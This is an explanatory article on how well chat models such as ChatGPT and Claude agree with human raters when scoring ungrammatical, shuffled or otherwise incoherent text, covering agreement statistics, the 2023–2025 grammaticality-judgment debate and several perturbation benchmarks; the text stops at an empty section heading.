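# Do ChatGPT and Claude agree with people when they score incoherent text?

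## Incoherent text, graders and what agreement means

ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are two of the best-known chat models, which are language models trained to answer instructions in conversation. Teachers, companies and researchers now also use these models to score essays, summaries and other models' answers, because a model returns a score in seconds and costs far less than a human reader. A model used this way is a grader, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

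One way to check a grader is to compare its scores with people's on incoherent text, meaning text that is ungrammatical, scrambled, off-topic, self-contradictory or meaningless. Some research already depends on how well models score such text. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that give harmful answers, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherency, so that nonsensical or off-topic replies that might look harmful by accident can be excluded. Any nonsense that GPT-4o fails to catch stays in the results.

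### How a chat model produces a score

The researcher first writes a prompt, which usually contains an instruction, a rubric listing what to look for, a scale, the passage and a rule about the form of the answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) print their prompts in full in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. For summaries, they tell the model that it is an expert in evaluating summaries, name four qualities to mark from 0 to 5, supply the source text and the summary, and ask for numbers with no explanation. Their rubric gives each quality one line, such as "logical flow and organization" for coherence. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) reuse the human raters' instructions where they can, adding only a list of permitted answers and an order not to explain. This makes the comparison fairer because people and model work from the same wording.

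A language model generates a score the same way it generates any other text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the score is the next token. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5 and the model gives a probability of 0.1 to "2", 0.6 to "3" and 0.3 to "4". Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) describe the options in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The researcher can take the most likely token, which is 3, or the software can draw a token at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same passage gets a 3 in about six runs out of ten, a 4 in three and a 2 in one. Random drawing is one source of run-to-run variance, the spread of scores when the text and prompt stay the same.

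The remaining option is to weight each score by its probability and add up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s) = 2(0.1) + 3(0.6) + 4(0.3) = 3.2$$

Much of the later work uses the name that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave the method in *G-EVAL*. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model first writes its own evaluation steps and then scores the text by the probability-weighted average. The average separates passages that would tie in whole numbers. For example, passages at 3.2 and 2.8 can both come out as 3. Calculating it requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Researchers then have to average the scores from repeated runs instead.

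A model may also reply with a refusal or a paragraph of advice instead of a usable score. Bavaresco and colleagues replace such replies with a random draw from the permitted answers, which keeps the number of scores equal across models but lowers the measured agreement of models that often reply this way. A low figure can therefore mean that a model judges poorly or only that it often fails to give a score.

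### Why incoherent text, and which kinds

Essays of ordinary quality are awkward to use as a test because two good teachers can give the same competent essay a 3 and a 4, and nobody can prove either of them wrong. If an experimenter shuffles the sentences in a passage, the experimenter knows what is wrong, and roughly how much, before anyone scores it. People can usually see the damage too. The experimenter can then compare the grader's score with both the human scores and the known fault. The second comparison matters because, as Bavaresco and colleagues warn, people and models can appear to agree simply because similar biases affect both.

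Incoherent passages also fill the bottom of the scale. When most passages are decent, a grader that gives everything a 4 will match human raters fairly often without distinguishing between passages. However, few people submit shuffled essays, and a grader that catches obvious incoherence may still miss the subtler kind in real drafts.

Faults differ in how much of a text someone must read to notice them. Broken grammar can be noticed within a single sentence, such as "The committee have decide that new bridge it will opening on Monday." A reader can still tell when the bridge opens. The errors reduce fluency (how well formed the individual sentences are, whatever they say) but mostly leave coherence intact (how well the parts fit together into one understandable whole).

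Text with scrambled order has the reverse problem, because each clause makes sense but the sequence is absurd, as in "The guests went home, the cake came out of the oven, and the host sent the invitations." Drift belongs in the same category. A speaker moves from topic to topic through local links, such as a shared word or a passing association, and never gets back to the point.

Contradiction can be harder to spot because the grammar and apparent order may both be intact, as in "Maria, who is an only child, spent the weekend at her brother's house." Each half makes sense by itself, so the reader has to compare the two, and in a long story they may be pages apart.

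Text can also be fluent but empty, as in "True presence is the horizon through which silence becomes its own beginning." The sentence is grammatical and doesn't contradict itself, but it makes no claim that anyone could check or paraphrase. People who write rubrics know that this fault is the most likely to get past a grader that rewards polish. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) note in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law-exam answers, that fluent writing can hide a missing step in the argument, and they instruct the grader to give no points for buzzwords alone.

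Prompts differ in which of these faults "coherence" covers. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) defines a coherent reply as one relevant to and consistent with the conversation so far, so a reply that contradicts an earlier turn should lose marks for coherence. Li and colleagues score factual consistency separately, as the match between a summary and its source. A summary that contradicts itself does not clearly fall under any criterion in their rubric. Coherence scores from two studies may therefore measure rather different things, even on the same scale.

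### Perplexity

A language model also yields a measure of oddity that involves no request for a score. Perplexity is how unexpected a text is to the model, computed from the probability it gives each word:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

N is the number of words (in practice, tokens) and p is the probability of each word given the words before it. If the model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. If the last word instead had a probability of 1/1024, the perplexity would be 16.

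Garbled grammar tends to raise perplexity for this reason. Fluent but empty text may not, since each word can still follow naturally from the last. A surprising sentence may also make sense. Perplexity therefore doesn't measure coherence by itself, but it is a useful comparison because it comes from the same kind of model as the grader's score and doesn't involve the rubric.

### Same order, different level

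"The grader agrees with people" can mean that both rank the texts in the same order (rank agreement) or that both give the same texts the same scores (absolute agreement). These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A panel of people scores five passages from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the panel's scores for each passage. The grader ranks the passages in the same order as the panel but scores each about one point higher. The pass mark is 3.

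| Passage | People | Grader | Difference | People's verdict | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | fail | fail |
| B | 1.8 | 3.0 | +1.2 | fail | pass |
| C | 2.4 | 3.4 | +1.0 | fail | pass |
| D | 3.2 | 4.0 | +0.8 | pass | pass |
| E | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | pass | pass |

The order is identical, and two of the three passages that people would fail get through.

Spearman's correlation compares only the ranks, and here it is a perfect 1.00. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and asks how closely they follow a straight line:

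$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-m_x}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-m_y}{s_y}\right)$$

x and y are the two raters' scores for each of n texts, m is a rater's average, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely that rater's scores spread around the average. The formula subtracts each rater's average, so adding one point to all of a rater's scores doesn't change the result. Pearson's r for the five passages is 0.99. Both correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, and neither indicates a problem.

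The mean signed difference measures the offset, which is how far a grader's scores are above or below those of human raters on average. It is the average of the grader's score minus the people's score, here +1.0. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a grader that gave all five passages 2.5 would have an offset of almost zero despite being useless. Some studies therefore add the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the differences regardless of sign.

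The intraclass correlation, or ICC, tries to put order and level into one figure. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, explain it as a share of variance, variance being the statistician's measure of spread:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

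The top line is the spread that comes from real differences between the texts. The bottom line adds the spread that comes from some raters being more generous than others, and then everything left over. This is the absolute-agreement form. A second form, for consistency, drops the rater term, so generosity costs nothing. In the notation of Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, absolute agreement asks how nearly y equals x, and consistency asks how nearly y equals x plus some constant c. For the five passages, with the panel's average treated as one rater and the grader as the other, the consistency form gives 0.99 and the agreement form 0.72. By Koo and Li's rule of thumb, the first is excellent and the second moderate. A paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the form has left out the part that matters.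 (Koo and Li also want at least thirty varied items and three raters where possible, so five passages can illustrate the arithmetic and nothing more.)

Cohen's kappa suits verdicts such as pass and fail. It corrects for the matches that two raters would produce by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. People and the grader match on three of the five passages, so p_o is 0.60. People pass 40% of the passages and the grader passes 80%, so p_e is 0.44 and kappa is 0.29. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) subtracts kappa from the raw match rate to measure how much the raw rate overstates a grader's agreement with people. Here the difference is 0.31, about half of the raw match rate.

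Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the five passages, alpha is 0.65 when disagreement is measured by squared differences between scores. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha to kappa because it handles varying numbers of raters, missing scores and different kinds of scale, and also uses it to compare a grader with itself across repeated runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports alpha together with Spearman's correlation. A low alpha with a high Spearman correlation suggests that graders differ in how high they score, while low values on both suggest that they disagree about the texts themselves.

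The right measure of agreement depends on what the scores are for. The example's grader is as good as the panel for picking the best of five drafts, but not for deciding which drafts are fit to publish. This distinction is older than chat models. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes it for people rating photographs, where a constant difference between raters may hardly matter for choosing the top few but does matter for a fixed cutoff.

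A steady offset is easy to correct. In the example, raising the pass mark to 4 makes the grader match all five of the people's verdicts. This works only if somebody has measured the offset against human scores and it stays constant. A grader might score text with broken grammar exactly as people do, but score fluent but empty text two points too high. No single correction would fix that, and the grader would also rank texts wrongly in a set that mixed the two kinds.

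### The human ceiling

A grader's agreement with people means little unless we know how well human raters agree among themselves, which is called the human ceiling. If a grader correlates with people at 0.6, it does about as well as one more person would when the people also correlate with one another at 0.6, but much worse when they correlate at 0.9.

Researchers compute the ceiling in more than one way. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures how many standard deviations a grader's kappa lies from the average kappa between human raters. Bavaresco and colleagues draw one person's answer for each item, correlate those answers with the combined answers of all the raters, repeat this 1,000 times and take the average. A grader can exceed this kind of ceiling. They attribute this to error in estimating the ceiling. A simpler reason is that one person's scores reflect that person's quirks, so a grader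 with fewer quirks may be closer to the group's average than most of its members are.

Reliability depends a good deal on whether it is calculated for a single rater or for the average of several. The formula that ten Hove and colleagues give for the average divides the error terms by the number of raters. If a single rater's reliability is 0.50, the average of five such raters reaches 0.83, because their individual quirks partly cancel out, even though no rater has become a better judge. One paper could therefore report 0.83 and another 0.50 for the same people.

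Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. Experts such as linguists, clinicians or examiners may agree more because they share training and a strict idea of what counts as a fault, but they may also agree less because they notice subtle things and weigh them differently. Crowd workers, who are recruited online and paid by the task, may disagree because some of them hurry, or agree closely because they all respond to the same surface polish. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features of the kind models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. The idea is speculative, as they say, but it is a reason to ask who the human raters were before accepting that a grader "matches humans". If fluent but empty text fools every rater on a panel, their agreement sets a very high ceiling for the grader's, and a grader that is fooled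 in the same way will reach it.

Even with the same raters, the ceiling on agreement depends on the texts. Koo and Li point out that a low ICC can reflect a lack of variety among the things rated. Almost any two readers will agree on how to rank a mix of clean and badly scrambled passages. If the same two readers score forty passages with one small contradiction each, their agreement may fall sharply even though they are just as careful.

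## Ungrammatical sentences judged by ChatGPT and by people

Broken grammar is the easiest kind of incoherence to test because linguists can usually identify the rule that was broken. In the first well-known comparison, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Two were versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 (tested in November 2022) and text-davinci-003 (January 2023). The third was ChatGPT, tested in February 2023, when it was built on GPT-3.5. The results started a debate that continues today, although the scores are now out of date.

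### The 2023 experiment

The 80 sentences covered eight constructions, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each. Readers are known to miss the errors in several of these constructions. In plural attraction, the verb wrongly agrees with a nearby plural noun instead of its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets are rusty." In center embedding, one clause sits inside another and a missing verb is easy to overlook, as in "The letter that the lawyer who the firm had hired was lost," where "the lawyer" has no verb. The other six constructions involved pronouns that don't match their nouns, comparisons that don't compare anything, superfluous pronouns, words like "ever" in the wrong place, misordered adjectives, and misordered adverbs.

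Each model judged every sentence ten times in random order, for a total of 800 answers. Eighty native English speakers, recruited online, did the same task. Ten of them were assigned to each construction and judged each of its ten sentences ten times, pressing C for correct or N for not correct.

The models were right 57% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing, but their accuracy differed greatly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues plot this difference without printing the figures. Because half of the sentences were grammatical, the figures can be calculated from each model's overall accuracy and its share of yes answers.

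| Model | Answered "yes" | Right on grammatical sentences | Right on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 75% | 82% | 32% |

The model that did best on grammatical sentences did worst on ungrammatical ones because it had a yes bias, meaning it judged nearly every sentence grammatical. People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. Plural attraction was the only construction where the models caught the errors more often than chance.

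The model also reversed its previous answer about 22% of the time when a sentence was repeated. Over ten repeats, an average of 1.8 answers went against its majority answer (the maximum possible is five). For text-davinci-002 on ungrammatical sentences, the average was around three, and its previous answer did not predict its next one. People changed their minds less on the ungrammatical sentences, and they became more consistent and more accurate over the repeats.

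Using each model's majority answer across repeated runs made the bias worse, raising the share of yes answers from 75% to 85%. Averaging removes random noise, but it doesn't correct a grader's bias towards approval.

Dentella and colleagues speculated that the bias might come from a default to yes when the answer is unclear, or from the scarcity of ungrammatical English in training data. They concluded more firmly that the tested models had not learned the rules of grammar and could not serve as models of human language ability.

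### The reply

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, used the same 80 sentences and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main objection was that the question tests both a model's grasp of English grammar and its knowledge of what "grammatically correct" means.

They then compared sentence probabilities instead of asking the models for judgments. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested (a minimal pair) and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. It was nearly always the grammatical one, except in center embedding, where the human participants had scored only 47%. The higher a sentence's surprisal (the lower its probability) relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for text-davinci-002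 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Both are GPT-3 models, so these results are not direct evidence about ChatGPT.

The human data also conflicted with the 2023 scoring, which counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of participants accepted it. Some participants accepted every sentence that used "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers now do. Hu and colleagues interpret these answers as real variation in English, not carelessness. If they are right, the scoring can mark a model wrong for agreeing with a large minority of people.

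Finally, people had pressed one of two keys, C or N, while the models had answered freely and the researchers had coded the replies. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the human instructions, including the choice of C or N, the yes bias disappeared for every model except text-davinci-002. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, including text-davinci-003, which had lost the bias. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than the human participants.

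In that last result, "higher than people" means closer to the linguists' labels, so a model that matches the labels where 43% of people don't outscores the participants by disagreeing with many of them. According to the original researchers, their sentences had also been online and publicly discussed before the retest, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

### How an improbable sentence can still get a "yes"

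A model can assign a sentence a low probability and still rate it acceptable, though this seems odd. In a made-up example, a model might assign "The keys to the cabinet is rusty" a lower probability than the same sentence with "are" and still rate it as acceptable.

The software calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it, without asking the model for a judgment. The two sentences are identical up to the verb. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.08 at that point and "is" 0.01. If "rusty" is equally likely after either, the faulty sentence is one-eighth as probable as the good one.

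When someone asks the model whether a sentence is grammatical, the sentence becomes part of a longer text that opens with a question, and the model calculates the probability that "yes" or "no" comes next. It doesn't look up the figure from the first calculation. The faulty verb affects the new probability, but so do the wording of the question, the usual answers to such questions in the training text, and whatever later training rewarded. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after the good sentence and 0.7 after the faulty one. "Yes" is still the likeliest answer to both, but if the software draws its answer at random according to these probabilities, the faulty sentence gets a "no" about three times in ten. Probabilities like these would produce both the yes bias and the changing answers that Dentella and colleagues saw.

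Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can still use the difference between a 0.9 and a 0.7 probability of "Yes". *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compared nine ways of getting judgments on English and Chinese sentence pairs. Computing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" was one of two methods that beat the usual comparison of sentence probabilities. The information was therefore lost when the answer was reduced to a single word, not when the model was asked for a judgment.

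Models can also miss a grammatical error when they explain their reasoning. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason about which of two sentences was more acceptable. Claude paraphrased both and then chose the wrong one, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence but not its grammar. The paper reports the same habit in other models. In ordinary conversation, we want a model to repair a faulty sentence in order to understand it, but the same habit can make it a worse grader.

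Hu and colleagues conclude that a model's wrong verdict on a sentence is weak evidence that the model lacks the grammar. Two of them had compared direct probabilities with three styles of question in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) extended the argument to small models. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan, who co-wrote the reply, compares the models to his five-year-old, who speaks well but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. He notes that base models (trained only to predict text) distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the probabilities they assign, but seem unable to give explicit verdicts. That ability appears after fine-tuning, even on small sets of instructions that contain no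 grammar questions.

The original authors think this is too lenient on models. People answered the same plain question without trouble. If every test a model fails is considered the wrong test for models, they argue, then nothing could count against the claim that models have human-like language.

The dispute over whether ChatGPT has grammatical knowledge that its judgments don't show matters less for grading than for linguistics. Someone who grades essays with ChatGPT receives only its judgments, so those need to agree with people's.

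### The missing cutoff

The original team answered in the same issue of the journal with *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024). They objected that people had judged single sentences while the models were given pairs to compare. If probability measures grammaticality, they reasoned, some cutoff should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best possible cutoff in Hu et al.'s data sorted 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about what the models had scored when asked for judgments.

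Within a pair, the grammatical sentence gets a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, but no single probability cutoff separates all the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept that no good cutoff exists and explain why we shouldn't expect one. In their account, the probability of a sentence s depends on the message m that a speaker wants to express and on whether the speaker expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or makes a slip (g = 0):

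$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. Suppose people mention one moon a thousand times as often as they mention several, and one in a hundred of those singular mentions leaves the "s" off the verb. Then the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" will be about ten times as common as the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, does assign the grammatical sentence a lower probability. Each extra word also lowers a sentence's probability, so a long enough grammatical sentence will be less probable than any given piece of short nonsense.

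The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same meaning and differ mainly in grammar. On large English test sets, GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3-70B picked the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. When the sentences were pooled instead of compared in pairs, the best score for separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones was only 0.75, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Adjusting for length and rare words helped a little.

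A later experiment limits what we can conclude even from pairs. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, changed the endings of 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". "Water cold" breaks the grammar, "cold tears" is merely strange, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. All eight open models, from the Gemma, Pythia, Mistral, DeepSeek, Olmo and Qwen families, assigned all three a lower probability than an ordinary ending such as "cold beer". But the strange endings were no more probable than the ungrammatical ones, and the senseless endings were less probable. The experiment tested only one kind of grammatical error, swapping the last two words. Still, it is good evidence that we can't tell from a high perplexity which fault a sentence has.

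### Scores instead of verdicts

People treat acceptability as a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no question can't capture. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) recounts that BERT and XLNet, language models that predate chat models, predicted average human ratings with correlations of 0.70 to 0.74.

ChatGPT also did much better on graded scales than one would expect from the 2023 verdicts. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, tested it on 148 constructions that ordinary speakers had already judged. ChatGPT rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them from 1 to 7, and chose between two sentences. Its judgments agreed with those of linguists in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the task and the analysis, with an overall estimate of 89%. They also correlated with laypeople's judgments in all three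 tasks, though the strength of the correlation varied. The sentences were different from the 2023 set, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change of scale alone.

GPT-4 gives similar results on narrower material. In *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025), its ratings followed the same pattern as people's for sentences in which a question word is far from its verb. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B usually rated grammatical sentences 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2. GPT-4 did worse in Norwegian, where its accuracy on one construction was 29%, compared with 83% in English.

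A model's answer to "Is this grammatical?" can also change when the prompt specifies whose standard of grammar to use. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), GPT-4o rated seven puzzling sentences from 1 to 7. When asked for the ratings that professional linguists would give, it matched the linguists' intended answers on five.

### Does the yes bias persist?

*Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), by the same authors, tested the next round of models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. These models also did better on grammatical than on ungrammatical sentences, and taking majority answers again widened the gap.

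The 80 sentences have been public since 2023, so rerunning them on current models would prove little. The nearest recent equivalent, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), uses new, private sentences. It tested 53 models between March and July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Professional linguists wrote the sentences in 30 languages, and the final set has 50 correct and 50 faulty sentences per language. The prompt asks whether the sentence has any grammar or spelling issues. This wording is useful because approving a sentence means answering "no", so a model biased toward answering "yes" would reject too many sentences.

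On average, the models approved too many sentences. They caught only 44% of the faulty ones, and missed errors outnumbered false alarms by about 1.2 to 1. This lean towards approval looks far milder than ChatGPT's in February 2023, when the ratio was nearly 4 to 1 (calculated from the table above), though the sentences are too different for an exact comparison. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards flagging instead. Claude caught 72% of the faulty sentences and passed 62% of the correct ones, while Gemini caught 78% and passed 58%.

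Burkert and colleagues score the models' verdicts with a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. The best two of the 53 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached only 0.36, and more than half were at or below chance. The scores are low because the linguists chose sentences that models find hard. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five weaker models misjudged it, and the hardest of these went into the test. On ordinary errors not selected for difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, so a current model will catch nearly all the broken grammar in a typical essay.

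The models' judgments are also unstable on the hard sentences. At default settings, the best and worst of a model's three runs in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy, about twice what sampling noise alone would produce. Extra reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. It raised GPT-5.5's score from −0.07 to 0.18 but lowered the score of xAI's Grok 4.20 from 0.20 to almost zero.

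Models also favor particular answers on tasks other than judging grammar. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favor "yes" on logic questions and others strongly favor "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models to separate the judgment, the answer word and the order of the options, which a yes-or-no question mixes together. The bias was widespread, but its makeup differed from model to model, so a correction worked out for one model can't be applied to another.

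M-GATE has no human baseline. Its labels come from linguists applying the official standard of each language, and many of its faulty sentences contain mistakes that native speakers often make themselves. Ordinary readers might well accept some of these sentences, so a model that misses an error the linguists marked may still agree with ordinary readers.

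## Passages damaged by a known amount

In a grammar test, the grader gives a yes or no answer about one sentence. With a whole passage, an experimenter can delete ten characters or fifty, or swap two sentences or shuffle them all, and check whether the scores fall as the damage increases. A grader can miss the damage, or detect it and still give the wrong score. For example, if it gives the lowest score to a passage with a few typos, it can't give a lower one to a passage full of them.

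### The DHP benchmark

In *DHP Benchmark* (DHP stands for "Discernment of Hierarchical Perturbation"), Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) damaged good texts in graded ways and tested whether models scored the damaged versions lower. They used 100 texts from each of six datasets, which covered summaries, story endings, answers to questions, and translations.

The damage comes at three levels. At the character level, software deletes letters or adds typos. At the word level, a language model introduces grammatical errors or replaces names and numbers with invented ones. At the sentence level, software shuffles the sentences, or a language model paraphrases a sentence and inserts the paraphrase right after the original. Longer texts are tested with both minor and major damage. For news summaries, which average 58 words, minor damage means deleting 10 characters or shuffling two sentences, and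 major damage means deleting 50 characters or shuffling all the sentences. The scoring model sees the intact and damaged versions in separate requests, so it can't compare them side by side.

Because every damaged text has an intact twin, the researchers can subtract one score from the other. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their direction, and then checks whether the large ones mostly favor the intact text. It produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the damage had no effect on the scores. Suppose a grader scores five summaries and every one loses points when damaged. If the damage made no difference, each summary would be as likely to gain points as to lose them, so all five would lose points only once in 2⁵ = 32 tries, and p would be 0.031. The benchmark converts this into a discernment score:

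$$D = \log_{0.05}(p) = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.05}$$

A p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a D of 1. The five summaries give a D of 1.16, which passes.

Most tasks have several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, and each criterion has its own p-value. Wang and colleagues combine them like this:

$$p = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j/p_j}$$

Here w_j is the share of votes that criterion j received when the team asked ten experts which criterion a given kind of damage should affect most. An unweighted version sets every w_j to 1. The weights matter when a grader lowers its score on the wrong criterion. Suppose typos lead it to lower its scores for relevance (p = 0.001) but not fluency (p = 0.30). The unweighted discernment score is 2.3, which looks like success. If all ten experts voted for fluency, the weighted score is 0.4, a failure. Llama 3 8B, a small open model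 from Meta, made this kind of error on translations.

Most of the models passed on average. The test covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and open models from the Llama 3, Vicuna 1.5, Mistral and Qwen families, but no Claude model. Newer models have since replaced all the tested ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest on nearly every task. Vicuna 1.5 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B fell short on translations from Chinese.

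The models did less well on their minimum score, which is their score on the kind of damage they handled worst. On summaries of scientific articles, every model except GPT-4 Turbo had a minimum below 1, so each of the others failed to mark down at least one kind of damage reliably. Story endings were the easiest. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to scientific terminology, which is plausible, but the summaries were also damaged proportionally less. A story ending averages 39 characters, so deleting five removes about 13% of the text. The minor level of damage for a scientific summary deletes 20 of about 800 characters, or 2.5%.

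A high discernment score shows that the drop is reliable, not that it is the right size. If the imaginary grader had lowered the scores of ten summaries instead of five, its discernment score would double to 2.3, even though the damage and the size of the drop stayed the same. A grader that takes half a point off every damaged summary gets the same discernment score as one that takes off three points.

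DHP deliberately uses a measure that ignores how generous a grader is. When the researchers put fictional names into news summaries, all five models they plotted lowered their scores. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen went from high scores to moderate ones, while GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna went from moderate scores to much lower ones. DHP has no human scores, so it can't show which group was closer to what readers would have given.

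*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test but also measures the size of the drop relative to the spread of the scores. It adds the reverse test, padding or restyling a text without adding information and checking that its score doesn't rise. One kind of padding appends the same empty sentences to every text. Chat models matched human ratings better than the other scoring methods did but were vulnerable to these manipulations, so a model that lowers scores for damaged text may still raise them for filler.

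### GPT and Claude on shuffled texts

In *LLMs as Tools for Evaluating Textual Coherence*, Barbosa and Campelo (2024) compared GPT and Claude models. To test local coherence (whether each sentence follows from its neighbors), they took 2,318 texts in English, Portuguese and Danish, shuffled the sentences of each text 20 times, and asked the models to label every version coherent or incoherent. To test global coherence (whether the text holds together as a whole), they asked the models to rate 2,142 texts low, medium or high and counted matches with human ratings. They also asked the models to find the faulty segments in 130 texts in which three annotators had already marked contradictions, irrelevant material, events out of order and similar faults.

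| Model | Local: correct labels | Global: matches with people | Faulty segments: kappa with the model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 97.8% | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 98.0% | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 97.9% | 98.2% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.8% | 96.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.4% | 95.9% | 0.80 |

These results come from automated requests. Most scores were somewhat lower when the researchers used the chat interfaces instead.

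The two families perform almost equally well. GPT-4o is slightly ahead on shuffled texts and faulty segments, and Claude 3 Opus is slightly ahead on global coherence. On shuffled texts, the gap between each company's best and worst model is far wider than the gap between the companies.

The percentages for shuffled texts are less impressive than they look. Each original has 20 shuffled versions, so a program that labeled everything incoherent would be right about 95% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku do worse than that. Some of the other published figures for GPT-3.5 don't fit this mix of texts either, so a difference of a point or less means little. On global coherence, even Llama 2 7B, which did poorly on the other two tasks, matched 96.8% of the human ratings, so the task can't have been hard enough to separate good graders from bad ones.

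The three human annotators, who could discuss difficult cases, reached a kappa of 0.83 among themselves. Barbosa and Campelo then added each model in turn as a fourth annotator and recalculated. Three of the six pairs among four annotators still consist of two people, so the new kappa partly reflects how well people agree with each other. If it is roughly the average over the pairs, GPT-4o's own agreement with people is about 0.83 and Claude 3 Haiku's is about 0.77. Llama 2 7B's is only about 0.33, although its reported kappa is 0.58. By this estimate, the best GPT and Claude models of 2024 found faulty segments about as well as another annotator would have, though the task didn't require them to rate how much each fault mattered.

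### Three models against three people

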